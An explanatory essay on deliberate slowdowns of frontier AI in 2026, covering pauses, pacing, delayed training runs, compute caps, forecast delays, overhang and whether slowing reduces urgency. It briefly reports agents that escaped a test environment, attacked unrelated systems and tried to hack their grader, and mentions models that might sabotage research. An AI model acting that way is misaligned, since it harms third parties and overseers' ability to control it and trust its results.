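# Slowing Frontier AI on Purpose: Urgency, Competition and the International Coordination It Requires

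## What a deliberate slowdown is and who has proposed one

A deliberate slowdown of frontier AI is any chosen reduction in how fast the most capable AI models improve. One company can slow its own work, a government can require companies to slow, or several companies and countries can agree to slow together. For years, most people who asked for this were outside the industry. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) described how a campaign of sceptics, academics and opponents of local data centres had won over co-founders and chief scientists of the leading laboratories. By September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the strongest models, had both supported some form of slowdown, though the forms they supported differ considerably.

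### Frontier AI, compute and recursive self-improvement

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work that produces their successors. A general-purpose model can write software, analyse documents and operate other programs, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023, but a rule that still used GPT-4 as its threshold today would cover many ordinary models.

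Compute means the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Developers use it for pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text), reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards the model for completing tasks), experiments, and running finished models for customers. Anthropic, in a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models", which makes it an obvious thing to limit. By early 2023, OpenAI had suggested that the most advanced projects might one day agree to limit how fast their training compute grows. But the size of the infrastructure complicates any attempt to monitor or enforce a slowdown, as Scientific American pointed out in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

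Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, which Favaro and Clark do not think anyone has reached. Anthropic reports that AI already does part of this work. By May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Favaro and Clark warn against reading the 52-fold figure as a speedup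 of real training, and people at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on.

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) used the phrase more loosely, to describe something already starting to happen across the industry. This looser sense is the one that matters for slowing down, because if each model helps build the next, progress speeds up and people have less and less time to study one model before a stronger one arrives.

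### Pause, pacing, delayed training and delayed release

News reports apply "pause" and "slowdown" to at least four different measures, and not all of them slow the improvement of capabilities.

A pause stops that improvement altogether for a time. The closest example so far is OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026, which bound no other company. It came after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, the company imposed a two-week stop on reinforcement-learning training for its latest deployment models. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources to safety work.

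Pacing, a term that spread in 2026, means letting AI progress continue at a limited rate. Amodei uses it to mean that companies take enough time to align their models (get them to pursue what their developers intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He says explicitly that he does not mean a halt to training. Anthropic, for example, adopted a waiting period on 30 November 2026. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Other research can continue during the wait.

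Delaying a training run postpones the next model. Anthropic announced such a delay on the same day, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that pretraining moves from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that more than 100 technical employees move from teams that push the frontier to projects such as alignment. Customers notice nothing at first because the current models stay available, but the next gain in capability comes later. How much later depends on what researchers do in the meantime, because the delayed run can use any better methods they find.

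A delayed release withholds a finished model from some or all of the public. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to put off the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split access into restricted tiers after US officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic's models. On its own, a delay slows little besides public access, because the developer can still use the model. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about working with the preview version of Claude Mythos, an unreleased model whose capabilities it disclosed on 7 April. The median respondent estimated producing around four times as much as without any AI model, though Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Even a twofold gain would mean that the model was speeding up Anthropic's research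 while nobody outside the company could buy it.

A single decision can combine these measures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that in early August OpenAI suspended some internal work on Astra, a model then in development, and delayed its wider release. Only the suspension bears on the speed of AI progress.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 petition

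The best-known early demand is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The institute published it on 22 March 2023 and counts 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. Nine days later, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to ban AI research in general or the use of systems already on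 the market.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because alignment researchers could not have used the extra months well. The models of the time could not act coherently as agents in the world and were not capable of serious deception, so there was little misbehaviour to study. He compares working with them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models, in his view, provide plenty of material. This is a fair point about alignment research, but the letter's signatories also wanted time to set up new regulators, auditing bodies and liability rules, and that work could start without deceptive models.

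The Future of Life Institute has since gone further with its *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025, which has 134,015 signatures and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The ban would have no set end date and would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it.

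On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up. Axios describes this as the first explicit call by a frontier laboratory for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Anthropic did not propose to stop, but it expected that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. It said that a meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A single laboratory could stop at once, but Anthropic thinks this would achieve much less because it would mainly change which company is in front.

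Employees across the industry took up the idea on 28 July in a short statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*, which thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints in full. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition puts pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Their one request is that the US government support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" once AI systems do much of the research. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they do not want a pause but do want to be able to have one later, with a third party's support.

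The list grew from 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), to 1,273 two days later (Le360, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development*, 2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signatories are a small share of each company's workforce. A tally that thezvi quotes, using staff totals from LinkedIn, puts them at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind. SpaceX's AI arm was notably absent. The petition carries weight because its signatories are senior and because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped to shape the wording, according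 to Axios.

The wording allowed people who disagree about what comes next to sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed without knowing whether slowing will ever be necessary, but he thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for it. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, could soon become urgent.

### Amodei's three steps

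Over the following weeks, discussion shifted from tools to actual slowing. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to pace the frontier together. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety bars. *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that Altman told his staff OpenAI could slow alongside other laboratories, though some of them might not agree.

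Amodei published his plan on 12 September, according to *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* (Chen, 2026). The first step is for each frontier company to embed a team of outside evaluators, for instance from the evaluation organisation METR, with ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the firms they oversee. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone. The step would not slow development directly, but it could allow other companies to believe a later promise to slow down.

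In the second step, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that some of this is legally difficult and will need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July petition, names antitrust law as one obstacle. The third step is global coordination, in which the United States and other democracies would try to work with authoritarian governments as far as possible, without understating how hard it is to verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in order. Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

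Altman backed pacing within two days and accepted that the shift towards safety would have a cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that leaders of some of the largest AI companies were joining the call. But support for pacing leaves open what it would involve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November essay that announced Anthropic's delay, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". That seems to conflict with his company's June statement, unless he means a general halt and the statement means a short, verified one. He now wants legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. On the same day, Altman asked for limits on how smart superintelligence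 can get relative to people, which could rise as confidence in safety measures grows. Such limits would cap the level of capability, whereas pacing limits how fast it rises.

All these proposals raise three questions. Would a slowdown weaken urgency, leading researchers and policymakers to see the danger as less near and less serious and put less effort into meeting it? Would it start competitive races or make existing ones worse? And what coordination between companies and countries does it need, including verification, the means by which each party checks that the others keep the agreement? The answers depend on how long the slowdown lasts. Two weeks at one company would leave little time for urgency to fade or competitors to catch up. The year or two that Amodei hopes for would give both far more time, and the parties to any agreement would have to verify one another's conduct throughout.

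## How much time different slowdowns buy

A slowdown buys time only if it delays dangerous capabilities. When they arrive depends on how many chips run experiments, how much the available models help with research, how many people work on it and when the next large training run begins. A measure that holds back only one of these for six weeks may delay dangerous capabilities by far less, because the others continue. For example, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run "very substantial", while forecasters who modelled it found that it delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Both can be right, because Amodei was comparing six weeks with the gap between competing companies.

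### What Anthropic did in November 2026

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints Amodei's reasons for moving pretraining from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted the extra weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei considers six weeks a lot because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

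The 14-day waiting period starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. It covers only research meant to make future models more capable, so alignment researchers can use the new model from the first day. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen it. He wants the law to require a waiting period for the whole industry, initially 60 to 90 days, that a government agency could extend substantially.

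Constantin also reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful use, improve. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards before the latest transfer of more than 100 people, which includes several of its most senior capabilities leads. The release pause does little to slow research, but the staff moves probably do, so an estimate for the postponed training run alone understates the combined effect of these measures.

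### The milestones and the estimates

Most published estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who simulate how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much slowdowns delay two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), matches the best humans at AI research and fully automates it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, propose testing for a SAR by asking whether a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have the world's best human team with no AI. The later milestone, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), can automate nearly all white-collar work.

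*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) measures the delay to superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) measures the delay to the intelligence explosion, the self-reinforcing acceleration that these forecasters expect once AI does the research itself. They call the period of very fast progress leading to superintelligence "takeoff".

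| Measure | Estimated delay | Delay to what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | SAR | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | about 4 weeks | TED-AI | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | SAR | Lifland |
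| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | about 3.5 to 5 months | TED-AI | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent cap on R&D compute from January 2027 | about a year | Intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so their broad agreement with Lifland doesn't independently confirm the figures.

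The forecasters also start from a very fast baseline, since they all expect a SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody slows down substantially. As recently as August, the most bullish of them gave even odds that one would arrive before 2029. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

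### A postponed training run

While a training run is delayed, most of the work that improves the next model continues. Researchers test new methods, the current model writes much of their code, and the company can use the chips set aside for the run for other work. The model therefore comes out later but is stronger than the one the company would have trained in November, which makes up for most of the lost time.

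Final training runs also use only about 10 per cent of companies' research and development compute, according to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a June 2026 essay. A rule that holds back only those runs therefore leaves most research untouched. If Anthropic's research continues during the six-week delay, as Lifland assumes, dangerous capabilities are delayed by about 5 to 7 per cent of that time. He thinks the simulation slightly understates the effect.

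The postponement can still be worthwhile even if it doesn't delay superintelligence. For example, Anthropic could use the weeks to make the next model's weights harder to steal.

### A waiting period

A waiting period slows the loop in which each model helps build the next. Normally a company uses a new model in its own research as soon as it can. Under a 60-day wait, its researchers continue with the previous model for 60 days, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. If the new model would have let them work 25 per cent faster, they do in 60 days what would otherwise have taken 48, and the wait delays them by 12 days. If it would have doubled their speed, the delay is 30 days. The delay would be the full 60 days only if research stopped completely.

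For one model, the time lost is W × (1 − v₀/v₁), where W is the length of the wait, v₀ is the speed of research with the old model and v₁ is the speed with the new one. The loss recurs with every new model, so a 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 60 days. If models improve in many small steps, the losses add up to roughly W × ln(S), where S is the speed of AI-assisted research at the milestone divided by its speed at the start. With a tenfold speed-up, ln(S) is about 2.3, so a 14-day wait would delay the milestone by about 32 days and a 60-day wait by about 138. These estimates are close to the 37 and 126 days that Gould and Bostock obtained from the full model.

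The formula also explains most of the spread in the table. AI speeds up research more between now and TED-AI than between now and a SAR, so the same wait delays TED-AI, the later milestone, by more.

Lifland's estimate is also generous in assuming that the 60 to 90-day wait applies to every incremental improvement of a model. Amodei's proposal covers only frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a series of modest upgrades and argue that none of them qualifies.

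Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simpler calculation. If six more generations of Claude separate us from the point of no return, and research stops completely during each 14-day wait, Anthropic's rule buys 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström regards this figure as optimistic and the offer as hopelessly inadequate. If researchers instead kept using the old model during each wait, and each new generation doubled the speed of research, each wait would buy only 7 days, for a total of 42.

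Gould and Bostock compare their result with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for and conclude that his proposal would not deliver it. A much longer wait before using new models for AI research might. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. They see another benefit, which a count of days does not measure: the wait would delay the point at which a model could sabotage the research or train its successor to share its own goals.

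### A cap on R&D compute

An R&D compute cap limits the share of its chips that a company may use to improve capabilities. To apply the cap, the company has to know what its chips are used for. Larsen and Dean propose that it log every job, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and classify each job by whether it helps improve capabilities. The company would then publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

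Their broad definition of capabilities work covers experimenting on algorithms and data, generating training data, training models, and running AI models that help with any of these. It also includes work that serves both safety and capabilities. In their example of a company today, 64 per cent of compute goes to capabilities R&D and 19 per cent to customers. If capabilities R&D is capped at about 20 per cent, the share for customers rises to 51 per cent, and safety research and misuse monitoring also get more. These figures illustrate the method and do not describe a particular company.

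A cap of 15 per cent would cut capabilities compute in this example to less than a quarter of its former level. How much that slows research depends on how far ideas and labour can make up for the missing chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times R&D compute to the power of 0.45. If labour stays the same, progress falls to about half its previous speed. But AI does a growing share of the labour, and it runs on the same capped chips. If AI did all the labour, and that labour shrank in proportion to compute, progress would fall to just under a quarter of its previous speed.

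Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports the AI Futures Project's own rule of thumb that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that rule, this cut would slow progress to a little over a third of its previous speed, so six or seven months of progress would take about a year and a half. A delay of about a year is therefore plausible if the explosion would otherwise come in the second half of 2027, though Larsen and Dean call their estimate rough and have little confidence in any single detail of the proposal.

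An older study, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), suggests a similar sensitivity to compute. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human. In the study's theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. Tests on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, found the roughly linear relation between the logarithms of training compute and time horizon that the theory predicts. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but tests on finished models cannot show how much a cap would slow the discovery of better algorithms.

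A cap on R&D compute slows research at once, because the company can run fewer experiments from the first day. A waiting period before deployment slows research little while models contribute little to it, and more as they contribute more. For this reason, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine the two. They find caps alone about as good as waiting periods alone, or slightly better, and would push for whichever is more politically feasible.

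The choice depends partly on why research has sped up. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for them. Allowing for this, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, while METR's estimate is 80 per cent. If he is right, limits on compute would slow research more than METR's figure suggests.

Caps and waiting periods both need enforcement, because a company could run forbidden experiments, or use a new model too early, on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore thinks that waiting periods need audited accounts of compute as much as caps do.

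A fixed percentage also lets capabilities compute grow with total compute. In the example above, a company whose total compute tripled every year would have as much capabilities compute after about 16 months as it had before the cap. To keep progress slow for longer, regulators would have to lower the percentage or limit total compute.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, giving safety research more compute delays new capabilities if the compute comes from capability research, but not if it comes from customers.

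Gan finds that the first option may still be a good one. In the baseline simulation, giving safety research more of the customers' compute early on reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. This is a strong argument against measuring a slowdown only by the days it adds. But the result depends on how much safety researchers learn from additional compute, and nobody has good data on that.

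### A full pause

Lifland and colleagues describe a simple way to enforce a full pause, which would also cover models that a company keeps to itself. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers. People could keep using existing models, but no chips would be left for training or experiments. The authors see this as a stopgap until the government can apply rules that let training resume.

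Such a pause delays the companies it covers by nearly one day for each day it lasts. OpenAI's partial pause in August would have delayed it by less, since smaller runs continued. The six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter would also have caused less delay per day, because it covered only the training of the strongest systems. Companies could have spent the six months experimenting with smaller models and used the results afterwards.

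Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei, of Anthropic, objects that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits. He also believes that companies can build it safely.

### Overhang and the rebound

Some of the delay may disappear when a slowdown ends. During the slowdown, chip makers keep improving their products and companies keep building data centres. Researchers outside the restricted companies, or inside them if the rules allow it, find better algorithms. None of this reaches the most capable models while the restriction holds, so unused compute and ideas accumulate, which is called an overhang. Once the restriction ends, companies can train a much stronger model for the same money, and the prospect of a larger gain attracts more investment.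 Progress is then faster for a while than it would have been without the slowdown.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* distinguishes between shifting the curve of progress and stretching it. A short early pause shifts the curve, so every capability arrives later but people get no extra time between one and the next. If progress rebounds after the pause and moves faster than it otherwise would, they get less time. Suppose three increasingly dangerous capabilities would arrive after 12, 18 and 24 months. A six-month pause followed by a rebound might move them to 18, 22 and 26 months. The last one arrives two months later, but the time from the first to the last shrinks from twelve months to eight.

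That is a loss if the most useful safety work has to wait for the first of these capabilities. Alignment researchers learn most from models that resemble the dangerous ones, and governments often act only once they can see an effect. The essay calls the period when these capabilities first appear a critical window, and argues that a slowdown should start before this window and last through it. A pause that ends just before the window can leave people worse prepared than no pause.

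It is uncertain how much of the delay a rebound would erase. According to the essay, progress does not return all the way to where it would have been. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives one reason, which is that companies learn from each training run. A run of 10²⁸ calculations would go better if the company had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though AI Impacts does not know how much better. A company that has skipped several steps therefore cannot simply take them all at once. Its researchers would also have gone without help from the models it did not build during the slowdown.

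A long pause could nevertheless create a very large overhang. Forethought, a research group, examines the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a US–Chinese deal that would stop software progress around 2030 while compute keeps growing. Compute would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, the explosion would be 25 times faster than without the pause if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year could then take about two weeks or a single day, which also makes it more tempting to break the deal. The calculation covers one plan and extends a rough rule far beyond today's amounts of compute, but it shows how a pause can make a later intelligence explosion more dangerous.

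Whether that is worth it depends on how dangerous AI would be without a pause. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it faster cannot make things much worse. But if the risk is 10 per cent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, a pause that lets compute pile up could raise the risk considerably.

Some slowdowns let more unused ideas and computing power build up than others. Little builds up during a 14-day wait, because the new model already exists and is put to use two weeks later. A cap on R&D compute slows both the discovery and the use of algorithms, so fewer unused ideas build up than under a pause on large training runs alone. But the cap doesn't stop data centres from growing, and when it ends, a company can very quickly move chips from serving customers to research.

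Forethought would respond to the growth of compute by adding no more chips and letting software improve slowly. One drawback is that secret projects can obtain better algorithms more easily than data centres. Another is that more efficient models may reason in a form people cannot follow, whereas more compute may let developers use larger models whose reasoning people can still read. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but prefers to begin by allowing software progress because adding chips later is easier than destroying them.

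The way regulators end a slowdown can also reduce the rebound. AI Impacts suggests that before limiting training runs, regulators plan what will follow the limit, such as safety audits of each large run or a ceiling that rises gradually. A gradual rise uses up some of the overhang and gives people time to study each stronger model before the next arrives. But it requires regulators to hold back companies that could already do much more, which gets harder the more chips and ideas those companies have accumulated.

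## The argument that a slowdown would reduce urgency

In Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, argues that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare. The objection is that people might prepare less each month, because it is easier to put off preparing for a danger that approaches slowly. If effort fell far enough, they could be less ready after two years than they would have been after one year without a slowdown.

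### The parts of urgency

Urgency about a danger has four parts: the belief that the danger is near and serious, the attention people give it, the money and staff they assign to it, and their willingness to accept losses, such as lost revenue or votes, to address it. A slowdown could weaken one of these without affecting the others.

The prospect of a slowdown can give people who already believe AI is dangerous a way to act on that belief. Elmore writes in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that she lacked the skills for technical safety research and saw no other way to help, so she planned for the case where disaster didn't happen and worked on animal welfare. When it seemed that the public and governments might support a pause, she quit her job to work on it.

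Attention can also rise without much willingness to make sacrifices. The July petition that Stan (2026) covered in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* did not commit any signatory to stop work. Two days after Amodei's September essay, White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported that developers were rallying behind Amodei, while policymakers around the world still could not agree on how to manage safety and innovation. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* said that nobody seemed willing to slow the race.

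Even a familiar danger with a promising remedy may attract little money and staff. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

### What moves researchers and policymakers

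Researchers show urgency mainly through what they choose to work on, and they seldom change field. Amodei joined AI in 2014 because of the progress he had seen, and by 2016 he was working on its risks. Funding and deadlines also matter, and expected timelines could affect funding. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* points out that expected timelines help determine which safety research is valuable. If transformative AI is near, it will probably resemble current models, so research on them is more useful. A researcher who comes to expect transformative AI later may therefore switch problems without working any less.

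Policymakers have to divide their time among many issues and respond to elections, crises and business lobbying. Futerman (2025), in *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, thinks politicians need to at least see slowing AI as a way to win votes. He expects that fear of unemployment could make it one, and notes that children's safety and deepfakes already have some political weight.

Two older theories explain why political urgency is so hard to maintain. The economist Anthony Downs, in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), described an "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts and those directly affected worry about a problem. Then some event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. As people gradually realise how much a solution would cost, they lose interest, and for a long time the issue gets only occasional attention. Downs noticed that the agencies and programmes created at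 the peak usually survive the decline and continue to have some effect.

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (John Kingdon, 1984) explains why governments act at some moments and not others. A policy window opens when officials recognise a problem, a workable proposal is ready and the political mood is favourable. It closes when the event that opened it drops out of view, attempts to act fail, or officials feel they have dealt with the problem.

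That last reason is the most worrying one for a slowdown, because legislators who see companies slowing down voluntarily may conclude that they no longer need to pass a law. But both theories also imply that fast progress cannot keep a window open for long, because the public loses interest even in problems that are getting worse. Advocates of a slowdown therefore have to compare it with a future in which political attention also fades, though perhaps later.

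### Who has made the argument

People mention the argument that a slowdown would reduce urgency more often than they defend it. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, lists "false security" as a moderately strong objection to a pause, but explains it only in one line, which says that a pause without progress creates complacency. AI Impacts' essay collects ten arguments against slowing AI, including losing an arms race and the ignorance of regulators, but does not list a loss of urgency.

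In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) raises the related worry that a partial pause could end because people feel its advocates "cried wolf", and that extraordinarily fast progress and a more intense international race could follow. Unlike the urgency argument, which is about how much people do during a slowdown, this worry is about the credibility of those who warn of danger.

Pieced together from such remarks, the argument has four premises:

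1. Urgency depends on visible progress.
2. A slowdown makes progress less visible.
3. When urgency falls, people prepare less each month.
4. The lost effort outweighs the added months.

If all four claims are true, a slowdown leaves people less prepared than they would have been without it. Someone who accepts the first three can still favour a slowdown, because the fourth depends on how much effort falls and how much time the slowdown adds.

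### Whether alarm depends on visible progress

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi writes that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come down to how fast people expect AI to progress and what they expect future models to be able to do. One of the two reasons Amodei gives for wanting to slow down is that AI progress has accelerated drastically since about the summer of 2026.

His other reason is the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face, in which AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident also alarmed many others, as thezvi reports. Their alarm shows that people respond to what models do as well as to how fast they improve. Existing models can cause such incidents during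 a slowdown, so alarm need not fade just because new models arrive more slowly. A slowdown that made incidents rarer would remove this source of alarm, but also some of the danger.

Visible progress also makes people more eager to build AI. Amodei entered the field hoping to speed up biomedical research, and only later came to work on the risks. Governments can react the same way. Futerman warns that a government that grasps the strategic value of superintelligence may see China as the threat rather than the AI. It would then feel great urgency, and respond by racing.

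A government that barely thinks about superintelligence can still slow AI because voters worry about jobs, and one that fully understands the danger may slow AI to protect itself. A government in between, in what he calls the "valley of doom", may understand enough to race but not enough to stop. For that government, less visible progress could reduce the pressure to race. The argument therefore needs the narrower first premise that visible progress produces urgency to prepare for the danger, not just urgency to build AI first.

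### What people would see during a slowdown

Amodei expects that with pacing, progress "will still seem fast". Whether he is right depends on how progress is measured and who is judging it. Researchers at a frontier company would notice a cap on experiments immediately. Most other people know AI through the products they use, and those products could spread even faster if a cap on R&D compute or a full pause freed more chips for customers.

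The spread of AI through the economy may raise political urgency. Futerman argues that if superintelligence takes longer to arrive, AI will have spread further by then, and more people will have lost their jobs to it or fear that they will. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, considers political will the first and most central bottleneck for serious restraint, but in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* he thinks it might change dramatically as evidence of the dangers accumulates and AI affects people's lives more directly. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord similarly argues that gradual progress would let people see the threat in increasingly capable systems, and that sceptics wrongly assume the dangers will remain as abstract as they are today.

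Ord's point is a better argument for pacing than for a full pause, because more capable systems stop appearing during a pause. Existing models would keep spreading, but this might make people worry about problems other than a loss of control. A public angry about unemployment may demand limits on where companies use AI and, as Futerman notes, might not object to its development. Attention to AI would then rise without much more preparation for a loss of control.

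A delayed release has the opposite effect to a cap on R&D compute, because it hides progress without slowing it much. One commenter on Grace (2026), *AI pause the case for ASAP*, thinks a pause in deployment greatly reduces outside scrutiny of companies' internal systems but only slightly reduces their incentive to develop new ones. The argument that a slowdown would reduce urgency is strongest for delayed releases, though they hardly count as a slowdown.

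A slowdown also signals danger publicly. Anthropic's delay of its training run made the news (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Karnofsky thinks, with very low confidence, that an American moratorium on the largest training runs would probably be good even before any progress on enforcing it internationally. One reason is that it would show other countries how serious the threat is and how urgently they need to understand it. Lifland wants an early pause partly to "signal seriousness to China".

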